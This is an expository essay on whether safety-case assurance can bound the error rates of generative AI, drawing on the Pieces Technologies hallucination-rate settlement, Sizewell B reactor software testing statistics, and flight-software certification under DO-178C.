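# Whether safety-case assurance can bound the error rates of generative AI components

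## What it means to bound an error rate

Safety assurance means giving good reasons, in advance, to believe that a system will very rarely cause harm. Engineers developed its methods for reactors, aircraft and railways. Regulators in the strictest of those industries expect a stated limit on how often safety-critical software fails, and a justification for that limit. Suppliers now sell generative AI, software that produces new text or images from patterns learned in data, for work where mistakes can also injure people. Whether the established methods can justify a limit on its error rate is an open question.

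In the simplest case, a supplier claims that its language model fabricates in fewer than one answer in a thousand, and a regulator asks for the evidence. In a similar real case, Pieces Technologies (2023), a Dallas company whose software drafts summaries of hospital patients' condition, announced a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.1% over more than a million summaries, and guaranteed it by contract. ("Hallucination" means fabricated content.) The company later advertised a rate of less than 1 per 100,000. The state investigated, and in a press release on the settlement the Texas Attorney General (2024) called the company's metrics "likely inaccurate". Pieces denied any wrongdoing and paid no penalty, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. It agreed to disclose how it defines and calculates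 any metric in its marketing, or to hire an independent auditor, as the law firm Goodwin explains in *Texas AG Reaches First-of-Its-Kind Settlement With Healthcare AI Company* (2024).

### Failure, fault and demand

Engineers distinguish failures from their causes. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. A fault is the cause, or presumed cause, of an error, which is an incorrect internal state that may or may not lead to a failure. In software, the fault that matters most is a bug, a defect in design or code that a programmer can locate and remove. A bug can lie dormant for a long time; a program that mishandles 29 February fails on one day in four years. A program can also fail while matching its specification exactly, if the specification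 did not describe what people needed.

A demand is one occasion on which a component has to act or answer. A reactor's shutdown system faces a demand when the plant drifts outside its limits, which may be rare, while a clinical summariser faces one each time a nurse opens a chart. For software that runs continuously, such as flight control, engineers state the probability of failure per hour rather than per demand. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) explains this distinction. The choice of unit can change the error rate substantially. If a summary contains forty statements, and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being false, then about 4% of summaries contain a false statement.

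### The five parts of a bound

A bound is an upper limit on the probability of a defined failure, per demand or per hour, across a defined population of uses. It differs from a measured rate. A model that makes no mistakes in a hundred test answers has a measured rate of zero, but that result doesn't justify promising a rate of zero. A regulator can use a bound only if it comes with a definition of failure, a population of demands, a number, a level of confidence, and the period or system version covered. The 2023 Pieces announcement includes only some of these.

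An error rate depends on how failure is defined. The company counted "severe" hallucinations, and told the state that it was developing a way to classify such errors by risk, which the wider industry lacked. The settlement, as quoted in Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, describes a hallucination as output that is "incorrect or misleading", which includes ordinary mistakes as well as invented content. A person, a program or another model must then decide whether each output counts as a failure. Engineers call this the oracle, or judge, and if it misses half the failures, the reported error rate is halved.

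The population was fairly concrete, consisting of summaries for more than 72,000 hospitalised patients in fields from internal medicine and organ transplantation to labour and delivery. The mix of patients matters because a model may do well on routine admissions and badly on transplant patients, in which case a hospital with more transplant patients will see a higher error rate. A system's operational profile is the probability distribution of the demands it meets in real use. Pieces also announced that the software would soon enter paediatric hospitals. The old figure would hold there only if somebody could argue that the profile, or at least the model's performance on it, stayed the same.

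The rate, below 0.1%, still allows up to a thousand severe errors in a million summaries. It was also easy to misread. The announcement's headline points gave it as "<.001" without a unit. According to Goodwin, the later advertising put it at less than .001%, and the added percent sign makes the rate a hundred times lower.

Pieces stated no confidence level. Confidence measures how strongly the evidence supports a bound, and is separate from the bound itself. Ladkin reads 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the claimed property holds, and 99% as better than 99-in-100. For a given amount of evidence, a tighter bound means lower confidence. On Ladkin's figures, a claim of under one failure in a thousand demands takes about 3,000 failure-free demands at 95% confidence and 4,600 at 99%. Pieces did not report how many of its million summaries anyone had checked, so a reader cannot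 work out the missing confidence level.

The million summaries came from the software's first seven months in use. The company said that during this period the error rate was "improving rapidly" and staff adapted the output to each customer's needs, so the pooled rate does not exactly describe any single version. In its announcement, the company also credited the low rate partly to "human-in-the-loop supervision". The bound therefore applies to the model with its supervisors, and a hospital that ran the model without them could not rely on it.

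Nuclear regulators specify bounds more fully, though not always precisely. STUK, Finland's nuclear safety authority, cites a national requirement that the failure probability of the reactor scram, the emergency shutdown, be less than 10<sup>-5</sup> per demand "with a good confidence". The requirement specifies the failure, the demand and the number, but leaves "good" to judgement. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation is more exact. Under its *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), conservative estimates of failure probability carry 95 to 99% confidence. A computer-based system gets credit for no better than about three failures in ten demands unless its owner justifies a lower figure, and inspectors regard 10<sup>-4</sup> per demand as the lowest failure probability that anyone can justifiably claim for a single such system.

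### Testing, proof and the assurance case

The most direct way to gain assurance is to run the system, watch for failures and infer how it will behave later. This inference yields a bound only if the tests are drawn at random from the operational profile, the oracle is always right, and the future resembles the past. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, consider this very demanding even for a target of one in a thousand. Ladkin gives two examples of how the inference can fail. In the first, software has a hidden maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on, so a customer whose data include that combination will see failures that never appeared in years of operation. In the second, developers assured the assessors that their program did not depend on GPS, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors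 switched on a GPS jammer.

Formal methods use a mathematical proof, rather than a sample of test cases, to show that a program meets its specification. For a routine that sorts a list, the specification might require that the output contain the same items as the input, in ascending order, and a proof would cover every possible list. The weak point of this approach is the specification. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby observe that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify the software against its requirements, although the industry uses very little formal proof. They trace the accidents to the requirements themselves. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the engineers had not dealt with the likelihood and the hazard of one faulty angle-of-attack sensor, so proving that the software met its requirements would not have removed the hazard.

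An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets a stated claim in a stated setting; when the claim is about safety, people call it a safety case. Stroud (2026), in *Assurance Cases*, traces the original concept to Lord Cullen's report on Piper Alpha, the North Sea oil platform where 167 people died in 1988, after which offshore operators had to show that they had identified their major hazards and reduced the risks as far as was reasonably practicable. The case generates no data of its own. It connects test results, proofs and reviews to the claim, and exposes the assumptions on which the connection depends. For the supplier's claim a minimal case, with made-up figures, might run:

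- Claim: when version 4.2 summarises adult inpatient records at these six hospitals, fewer than one summary in 1,000 contains a fabricated statement, with 95% confidence.
- Argument: the tested summaries are a random draw from that same work, the reviewers recognise every fabrication, and a failure-free sample of this size supports the bound.
- Evidence: reviewers compared 3,000 randomly drawn summaries with the patients' records and found no fabrication.
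- Evidence: in a separate trial the same reviewers caught all 200 fabrications that the testers had planted.

The claim contains all five parts of the bound. Sceptics should focus on the argument, and Bloomfield and Rushby want their doubts written into the case as "defeaters", which the case's developers must then refute or accept as remaining risk. An obvious one is that planted fabrications may be easier to spot than real ones. If the reviewers miss half of the real ones, 3,000 apparently clean summaries support a bound of only about two in 1,000. A real case has many layers of such claims, each supporting the one above, and should end with judgements of how safe the system is and how confident anyone can be in that assessment.

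### How a language model produces text

A language model is a neural network that has learned from a large amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Given the text so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program around it draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until it draws a marker that ends the answer. For example, if a patient's record lists a penicillin allergy and the draft so far reads "The patient is allergic to", the network might give "penicillin" a probability of 0.9 and spread the remaining 0.1 over latex, aspirin and thousands of other tokens. About one run in ten would then name something else, in an equally fluent sentence. An operator can remove this randomness by having the program always take the most probable token, but the answer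 will still be wrong when that token is wrong, because the basic procedure does not check the finished sentence against the facts.

A language model can produce different outputs from the same input, so it may summarise a record correctly on one run and wrongly on another. Most older software lacks this source of chance. A conventional program, started from the same state, gives the same output for the same input, so its probability of failure comes from the variety of demands. A bound on a language model's error rate may therefore refer to many different records or to repeated runs on a single one, and evidence for one kind of bound does not automatically support the other.

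A model fabricates content when it states as fact something that neither the source material nor the world supports. MedCity News (2024) gives the example of a model that reports a throat infection when the record mentions a blocked nose and a sore throat due to Covid-19. Omission and contradiction are separate failures. If the record documents a drug allergy, a summary that leaves it out is an omission, and a summary that states the patient has no allergy is a contradiction. Abridge, a company that makes note-writing software for clinicians, sorts statements by their support in the transcript of the visit, from "directly supported" through two grades of inference to "unmentioned" and "contradiction", and grades the severity of unsupported ones separately. An unmentioned statement may still be true. For example, a summary might correctly add that ibuprofen can irritate the stomach, though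 no one said so during the visit.

These distinctions matter to a bound because the failures need different oracles. A reviewer can find fabrications and contradictions by checking each sentence of the summary against the record, but to find omissions the reviewer has to start from the record and decide what the summary should have included. A supplier can also lower one rate while raising another. A model that writes very little will fabricate very little but omit a lot, so a limit on fabrication alone would still allow a summary that leaves out the allergy.

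### The difficulty, and a scale

Classical assurance supports its strongest claims indirectly. Nobody can run enough tests to observe a failure rate of one in a billion, so engineers examine the software's design and construction until they have good reason to believe that few or no faults remain. They then infer that failures will be rare, and support the inference with a feasible amount of testing. This inference has little basis for a language model, because the model can fabricate even when every line of its code is correct. A theorem in *Innovation* (2026) shows that, within its framework, any model that assigns probability to statements beyond its training data must assign some of it to fabrications. Bloomfield and Rushby list hallucinations among "faults within the system", but a programmer cannot find such a fault on a particular line and delete it. There is also usually no full specification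 to check against. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study for the British nuclear regulator, cites this general lack and the opacity of the models as limits on what testing can show. Developers can and do make fabrication less common, but Mohandas (2026) points out in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* that existing remedies reduce the average error rate without giving explicit control over how often failures occur in repeated use.

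The required bound depends on the harm. Bloomfield and Rushby offer a rough scale. Fierce Healthcare reported that Pieces had generated 5.4 million summaries by the time of the settlement, a number that helps illustrate the scale's steps.

| Level of assurance | Failure rate it supports | Failures to expect in 5.4 million summaries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1 in 1,000 (10<sup>-3</sup>) | 5,400 |
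| Modest | 1 in a million (10<sup>-6</sup>) | about 5 |
| Strong | 1 in a billion (10<sup>-9</sup>) | almost certainly none |

The strong level comes from commercial aviation, where it applies per hour of flight. Bloomfield and Rushby call the allocation speculative, since the right figure for any system depends on how many copies are in use, what people use them for and how bad a failure would be. They also apply the scale loosely across rates per hour and per demand, so it supports little more than order-of-magnitude comparisons. On this rough scale, the rate that Pieces advertised in 2023 is at the weak level. Its later advertised rate, fewer than 1 per 100,000, is ten times stricter than the best figure that ONR's inspectors would accept for a single computer-based safety system at a nuclear plant.

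## How Sizewell B's reactor software got a failure bound from random tests

Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on England's Suffolk coast, relies on a computer-based primary protection system whose failure bound came from random testing. The station is Britain's only working pressurised water reactor. It has generated electricity since February 1995, and ONR (2025) reports that its owner hopes to run it until 2055. When a pipe breaks or a pump fails, the protection system has to shut the reactor down and keep it safe. Wilson's *Writing software to control Sizewell B Nuclear Power Station* lists neutron flux, power density and control rod alignment among the quantities the system monitors or calculates. Four channels do this in parallel and vote, and any two of them can trigger a shutdown.

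A secondary protection system, which contains no computer, backs up the primary one. A minister told Parliament that the primary system would protect against all faults and the secondary against "the less unlikely faults" (Hansard, 1989). The primary system's software would therefore have no backup for the rarest faults.

ONR gives the target for the two systems together as 10<sup>-7</sup> failures per demand, typically made up of 10<sup>-3</sup> from the software-based primary system and 10<sup>-4</sup> from the secondary. Engineers may multiply the two figures only if the systems fail independently. If the secondary system failed on 1% of the demands where the software failed, instead of one in 10,000, the combined figure would be 10<sup>-5</sup>, a hundred times worse. The justification therefore relied on the secondary system being simple hardware that had little in common with the software.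 ONR still regards it as an open question whether anyone can show that two complex computer systems are independent. Having a secondary system also kept the software's own target at one failure in 1,000 demands, which testing can feasibly demonstrate.

### What the regulator asked for

The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, ONR's predecessor, would not let the software operate until the station's owner, Nuclear Electric, had made an acceptable safety case. According to a 1991 ministerial answer (Hansard, *Sizewell B*), the inspectorate required excellence of production, an independent assessment of the design, and comprehensive testing. It had developed a "special case procedure" for software-based protection, which Hunns and Wainwright (1992) explain from the regulator's side in *Software-based protection for Sizewell B*.

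Part of the evidence came from static analysis, which examines a program's text without running it. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) reports on this work and cites a related study by Nuclear Electric engineers on showing that the program stored in memory chips matches its source code. Without that match, an analysis of the source code might not apply to the program that protects the reactor. Static analysis can find faults for programmers to remove, but it doesn't produce a failure rate.

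Getting a failure bound requires running the system. *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) describes plans to do this on a representative set of the equipment, using a test harness from Rolls-Royce and Associates. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) gives the statistical design. It does not name the reactor, but the details match Sizewell B. The system would have to respond correctly to all 5,000 simulated demands, which would be statistically representative of those in real use.

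Accounts differ on whether the regulator required this test. Littlewood and Wright, one of whom took part in the discussions, write that the utility volunteered it and that the licence rested on qualitative arguments. *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) places it within the confidence-building programme that the regulator required. On either account, the number was only one part of the evidence the inspectors had when the station started up.

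### The zero-failure rule

Let p be the system's true probability of failure on a demand drawn at random from its operational profile. It handles one such demand correctly with probability 1 − p, and n independent demands in a row with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The bound at confidence C is the value of p at which a clean run would have had a probability of only 1 − C:

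(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 1 − C, so p = 1 − (1 − C)<sup>1/n</sup>

A system with a failure probability above this bound would have had less than a 1 − C chance of passing all n tests. The number of tests without a failure needed to meet a target bound p with confidence C is ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

| Target bound | Clean tests at 50% confidence | At 95% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
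| 1 in 10,000 | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

For small p, the number of tests required is close to 3/p at 95% confidence and 4.6/p at 99%, so a bound ten times tighter takes ten times as many tests. Testing on this scale is practical for a reactor's protection system but entirely impractical for flight software, whose target is one failure in a billion hours. ONR allows the 50% column only for best estimates in a model of the whole plant's risk. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), a common position of eleven regulators and technical bodies, rounds the last figure in the table up to about 50,000. It also calls for "extreme caution" over any claim below 10<sup>-4</sup>.

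Bishop and Povyakalo report that the final version of Sizewell B's software was tested on the 5,000 demands to support a claimed failure probability of 10<sup>-3</sup> per demand at 99% confidence. The claim implies that the software had no failures in the test, because a single failure would have raised the requirement to 6,636 demands. By the rule above, 5,000 demands without a failure give a bound of about 0.00092 at 99% confidence.

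When a test does include failures, the usual method is the Clopper-Pearson interval. After k failures in n tests, its upper limit is the value of p at which a result as good as the one observed, meaning k failures or fewer, would have had a probability of only 1 − C:

Σ<sub>i=0…k</sub> (n choose i) p<sup>i</sup> (1 − p)<sup>n−i</sup> = 1 − C

With k = 0 this becomes the zero-failure rule. The lower limit is the value of p at which k or more failures would have been equally improbable. If a system fails once in 5,000 demands, p lies between about 0.000002 and 0.00133, with 99% confidence for each limit and so 98% for the interval. The measured failure rate is a fifth of the target of one in 1,000, but the system misses the target because the upper limit is above it.

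### After a failure

In practice, a nuclear regulator would not let the test continue to 6,636 demands. It will not license software with a known fault, however good the statistics, so the operator has to find and remove the fault, then test again. The simplest policy is to treat the repaired system as new and repeat the full 4,603-demand test, with no credit for earlier successes.

Littlewood and Wright show that this policy is less cautious than it looks. A system with a true failure probability of one in 1,000 passes such a test about once in a hundred attempts, so an operator who keeps retesting will eventually get a pass even if nobody fixes anything. The policy also doesn't count an early failure as evidence that the quality of the work may be poor.

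Their own rules take earlier failures into account. They start from a probability distribution that treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and update it with each test result. The requirements from this Bayesian calculation are exactly one demand lower than those from the classical method, so the opening test is 4,602 demands. After one failure the total rises to 6,635, and the next test is whatever remains of that total. A failure on the 1,000th demand therefore means 5,635 further demands without failure, while a failure on the last demand of the opening test means only 2,033.

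Littlewood and Wright dislike that last result because it makes the next test easier after a failure. They also doubt that a bound on p is the right target. Being 99% confident that p is below 0.001 leaves a 1% chance that it is higher, possibly much higher. They would rather set a target for the probability that the system handles a stated number of future demands without failing. With their starting distribution, after n demands without a failure, the probability that the next m also succeed is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). So 4,602 demands without a failure give 99% confidence that the next 46 will all succeed, but only 82% confidence that the next 1,000 will.

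| Failures so far | Total demands for 99% confidence that p is below 0.001 | Total demands for 99% probability that the next 46 succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 18,481 |

With the target in the right-hand column, a failure always makes the next test longer than the one before. Even if the system fails on the 4,602nd demand, the repaired system must handle another 4,627 demands correctly.

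Both sets of figures assume that the repair leaves p unchanged. This is pessimistic if the repair works but optimistic if it introduces a worse fault, and Littlewood and Wright concede that their model cannot represent a bad repair. Their advice does not seem to have replaced the simple policy. More than twenty years later, Bishop and Povyakalo describe the practice as correcting the software and retesting "from scratch". However, when independent checks find a significant number of faults, ONR requires the operator to correct them and also re-examine the production process for similar errors elsewhere.

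### What the bound assumes

EDF Energy (2024), the company that now runs Sizewell B, requires that tests be drawn at random from the operational profile, that an oracle catch every failure, and that no test result influence another. The bound also requires that the tested system be the one in service.

The operational profile was the hardest of these to supply, because real emergencies are too rare to sample. Littlewood and Wright describe how the engineers built one in two stages. The engineers first listed scenarios, such as a pipe break with loss of coolant, and gave each a probability. They then assigned distributions to the details within each scenario, such as the size and location of the break. Each test began with a random draw of a scenario and its details, which the utility's simulator turned into a sequence of sensor readings.

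The parties agreed that the simulator could produce representative demands, but the scenario probabilities remained estimates, and errors in them can change whether the system meets its target. Suppose the software fails on a tenth of the demands from one scenario and on no others. If that scenario makes up 0.5% of the profile, the calculated failure probability is 0.0005, which meets the target. But if the scenario actually makes up 2% of emergencies, the true probability is 0.002, twice the target. More tests drawn from the same profile would not reveal the error in the estimate.

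Independence was easier to defend because demands on a reactor's protection system occur far apart, and operators normally reset it after each shutdown, so the software starts from the same state every time. The testers could reproduce this by resetting the software between tests. For convenience, they ran the demands in batches, one scenario at a time. The statistics remained valid provided that the testers drew the whole set at random beforehand and ran all of it before counting failures. For assessors who doubt independence, Salako and Zhao (2022) show how to include this doubt in the calculation, and derive conservative bounds for a nuclear protection system under varying degrees of scepticism.

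The oracle, which judges whether each test response is correct, was unusually simple because every simulated emergency should end in a shutdown. The parties accepted that they could judge each response correctly. ONR warns that building an oracle can be difficult for other systems. A judge of free text can make many more mistakes, and a bound must allow for them.

The testers used the final version of the software but had the hardware for only one of the in-service system's four channels. Bishop and Povyakalo show why this can be enough. If the channels run identical software, an input that makes one channel's software fail will make them all fail, so a test of one channel is as informative about the software as a test of the whole system. Hardware failures need a separate analysis. If the software differs between channels, testing them separately can give a much looser bound. In their example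 of three differing channels, of which any two must work, 3,000 tests split 2,800, 100 and 100 give a bound fifteen times looser than 3,000 tests of the complete system. If the software is changed later, ONR expects the operator to analyse the effect on safety and test the modified version on identical equipment.

### Where the failures come from

None of this arithmetic assumes that failures come from bugs. For any system, p is a weighted average over the possible demands:

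p = Σ<sub>x</sub> π(x) f(x)

Here π(x) is the probability of demand x in the operational profile, and f(x) is the probability that the system fails on that demand. Conventional software is repeatable, so f(x) is either 0 or 1. The uncertainty is about when an input that triggers a fault will next occur, and *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* concludes that the same probabilistic measures suit both design faults and random hardware failures.

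A language model's output can vary from run to run, so f(x) can be anywhere between 0 and 1. The weighted average p is still a single number, and the probability of n tests without a failure is still (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, as long as each test uses a fresh demand and a fresh run. In principle, 4,603 randomly drawn summaries without a fabrication would support the same bound for a clinical summariser as the same number of clean shutdowns did for the reactor. The summariser's owner would still have to meet all the assumptions about the profile, the oracle and the version in use.

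The rest of the reactor's safety case is harder to apply to a language model. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software states that its positions still apply to artificial intelligence, including machine learning. One of them requires that reviewers be able to trace code to its requirements and verify it against them, which nobody yet knows how to do for a language model's learned weights. The rule against licensing a known fault is also hard to apply. If a model fabricates once in 6,636 test summaries, the bound on its failure rate is still one in 1,000 at 99% confidence, but there may be no fault to remove, and a regulator would have to decide whether to license a component it had already seen fail.

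## Why flight software's failure rate cannot be shown by testing

The software at Sizewell B needed a bound of only one failure in 1,000 demands, because a second protection system without a computer backed it up. Airliner software has a much stricter target of about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. No feasible test can demonstrate such a low rate, so aviation regulators accept software on other grounds, and engineers who want a number have to infer it.

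### Where the one-in-a-billion requirement comes from

The figure goes back to Concorde, according to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on aircraft systems. In the 1960s British regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours, and estimated that a tenth of them came from the design of the aircraft's systems. They concluded that systems should cause fewer than one severe accident in ten million hours. Adding up the probabilities of every hazard proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 ways for its systems to cause a catastrophe, and gave each an equal share:

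10<sup>-6</sup> × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10<sup>-9</sup> per flight hour

The FAA adopted the number in 1982 and has kept it. A catastrophe means multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The rule is qualitative and requires a catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable", meaning so rare that nobody expects it during the operational life of all aircraft of the type. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, whatever its probability.

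Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a limit of 10<sup>-9</sup> failures per hour is less extreme than it looks. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. They also note that the FAA's figure excluded software faults, and argue that a figure based on the risk to passengers would have to cover every cause of failure, including design mistakes.

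### Why testing cannot reach it

Suppose a program has run for t<sub>0</sub> hours without failing, its failure rate is constant, and the observer knows nothing else about it. Littlewood and Strigini show that the probability of another t hours without a failure is then

t<sub>0</sub> / (t<sub>0</sub> + t)

After a failure-free run of any length, the chance of another equally long one is 50%. Testers would therefore need a billion failure-free hours to have an even chance of a billion more. Bloomfield and Rushby put that at around 115,000 years, and a thousand copies running in parallel would still take more than a century. Under the zero-failure rule, 95% confidence in the rate requires three times as many hours.

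Also in 1993, two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined methods that people hoped would shorten testing. One was the reliability growth model. Programmers normally fix each bug as it appears, and the model uses the record of these fixes to predict the failure rate of the repaired program. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to data from an earlier experiment, in which removing six bugs from one program cut its failure probability from 0.98 per input to less than 0.001. Flight software that handles ten inputs a second would need a failure probability of about 3 × 10<sup>-15</sup> per input. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that level, and it would take some 340,000 years of testing for the last of them to appear. For the other five programs in the experiment,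 the figure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Better models would not help much, because the faults that cause frequent failures turn up first. Those that remain take longer to find, and removing them improves reliability less. In Littlewood and Strigini's example of a command and control system, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

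Another hope was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. If each of three versions fails on one execution in a million, and they fail independently, at least two will fail together on only about three executions in a trillion. But this calculation needs separate evidence that the failures are independent. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that this happens because some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail.

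A longer experiment would not show whether versions of very reliable software fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably show no coincident failure, and the testers might conclude that the versions were independent. The system would then fail hundreds of times more often than they had calculated.

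Littlewood and Strigini also considered the developers' track record. If a method has produced n sufficiently reliable programs in n attempts, and the observer starts with no opinion of it, the probability that the next program will also be sufficiently reliable is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes in ten attempts give a probability of 92%. They concluded that even if engineers did achieve a failure rate of 10<sup>-9</sup>, nobody would know until the product had been in service for a very long time. Butler and Finelli saw two alternatives, relaxing the requirement or giving up measuring it by experiment, and liked neither.

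### What DO-178C asks for instead

Aviation regulators gave up measuring the failure rate of flight software and rely instead on development assurance, which is meant to give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and code. The current standard for airborne software, DO-178C, dates from 2011, and regulators in America and Europe accept it as a way to show compliance with their rules. *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, published by the European regulator EASA, explains that the standard consists of objectives for each stage of the work, activities that can meet them, and descriptions of the evidence that they have been met.

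The software's level, and so how much work its developers must do, depends on the worst failure condition it could contribute to. Level A has 71 objectives, level D has 26, and level E, for software with no effect on safety, has none.

| Level | Worst failure condition | FAA guideline for that condition, per flight hour | Structural coverage required |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10<sup>-9</sup> or less | Modified condition/decision coverage |
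| B | Hazardous | 10<sup>-7</sup> or less | Decision coverage |
| C | Major | 10<sup>-5</sup> or less | Statement coverage |
| D | Minor | 10<sup>-3</sup> or less | None |

Requirements have to be traceable. A reviewer should be able to go from any requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and from any piece of code back to the requirement that calls for it. Code that traces back to no requirement needs an explanation. At the higher levels, many of the checks must also be independent, meaning that someone other than the author does them.

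Structural coverage measures how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. The testers write their tests from the requirements, then see which parts of the program the tests reached. Suppose the panels on top of the wing that help an aircraft to slow down, the spoilers, should open after landing if the pilot has armed them and either the wheels carry weight or the wheels are spinning. These four tests would be enough for level A:

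| Test | Armed | Weight on wheels | Wheels spinning | Spoilers open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | no | yes | no | no |

Decision coverage requires only that the whole decision be true in one test and false in another, so tests 1 and 4 would satisfy it. Both tests would still pass if the programmer had forgotten to check for spinning wheels. Modified condition/decision coverage requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the weight, tests 2 and 3 only in the spinning, and tests 1 and 4 only in the arming. Test 3 would expose the programmer's omission. These four tests cover half of the eight possible combinations, but a decision with ten conditions may need as few as eleven tests out of 1,024.

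Developers can replace some reviews and tests with mathematical proof under DO-333, a formal methods supplement that the FAA recognises alongside the main standard. The specification may be wrong, however, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that the proof itself can also contain a mistake, in which case nobody can say how high the program's real failure rate is.

A team can meet all 71 objectives and still have no failure rate to report. The 10<sup>-9</sup> and the coverage requirement share a row of the table above, but neither can be calculated from the other. Rapita Systems, which sells tools for testing avionics software, says there is no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for design errors. The standard gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's reason, which is that available methods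 "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

Littlewood and Strigini thought this unsatisfactory. On their reading of an earlier edition, the standard demanded a very low failure probability and then, because nobody could prove it, accepted some other, insufficient method of certification. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complain that people had since used their argument to defend the practice, saying the standard was right not to require a demonstration of 10<sup>-9</sup> if nobody can give one. Other practitioners oppose assigning any probabilities to design faults, and regard doing so as an invitation to self-delusion. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone puts a number on it. They think the public should know if the calculation shows only limited grounds for confidence in a new flight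 control system.

### From process evidence to a failure rate

The 2011 article also suggests using development practice as evidence. Good practice aims to avoid and remove bugs, so it is poor evidence that a program fails at some particular low rate, but better evidence that it has no relevant fault and so will never fail in the way that matters. For Bloomfield and Rushby, experts who are 95% confident that the assurance work succeeded are accepting a 5% chance that the software contains a fault. This prior probability has no obvious counterpart for a language model, which can fabricate without having a fault.

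Conservative Bayesian inference combines the prior with a period of failure-free operation. Let θ be the prior probability that the program is free of relevant faults. If it has one, it fails at some unknown rate λ per hour, and gets through n hours without failing with probability e<sup>−λn</sup>. After n clean hours, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the next m hours will also be clean:

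[θ + (1 − θ)e<sup>−λ(n+m)</sup>] / [θ + (1 − θ)e<sup>−λn</sup>]

Since nobody knows λ, the conservative step is to use whichever value makes the answer worst. A fault with a very high failure rate would almost certainly have shown up in the first n hours, and one with a very low rate would probably stay hidden for the next m as well. The dangerous ones lie in between. For θ = 0.95 and m = 10n, the worst is a fault that causes a failure once every 4.1n hours on average. It has a 78% chance of getting through the test unnoticed, and then a 91% chance of causing a failure in the next 10n hours. Putting it into the formula gives

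(0.95 + 0.05 × 0.069) / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.784) ≈ 0.964

So the program has at least a 96% chance of running for another 10n hours without failing, whereas an observer with no prior knowledge would put the chance at one in eleven. Bloomfield and Rushby are referring to this difference when they say that, with 95% prior confidence, n hours without failure make another 10n likely.

| Further hours, after n clean hours | Chance of no failure, with no prior knowledge | Worst-case chance, with a 95% prior |
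|---|---|---|
| n | 50% | 98.7% |
| 10n | 9.1% | 96.4% |
| 100n | 1.0% | 95.3% |

The right-hand column never falls below 95%, however far the prediction extends beyond the factor of ten, because the prior gives a 95% probability that the program never fails. Most of the assurance therefore comes from the prior. The testing guards against the possibility that the program can fail and will do so soon.

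The same method also bounds the failure rate. If the prior probability that the software is fault-free is 95%, then after n hours without a failure, the chance of a failure in the next hour is at most about 0.019/n. Lowering that bound to one in a billion takes 19 million failure-free hours, or about 2,200 years of running a single copy. That is about a fiftieth of the time testing would need without the prior, but it is still far too long.

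### Starting with a small fleet

Bloomfield and Rushby close the remaining gap with an argument they call bootstrapping. The billion hours are spread over the life of the whole fleet, and only a few aircraft will fly in the first year. Roughly thirty aircraft flying ten hours a day might total 100,000 hours that year. With a 95% prior and the factor of ten, confidence in the first year requires 10,000 hours of testing, which ten copies of the system could complete in six weeks. If the year passes without a failure, there is enough evidence for about ten times as many hours again, and so on as the fleet grows. Five such stages take the total past a billion hours. The total worst-case risk stays bounded because the risk at every stage depends on the same 5% chance that a fault exists.

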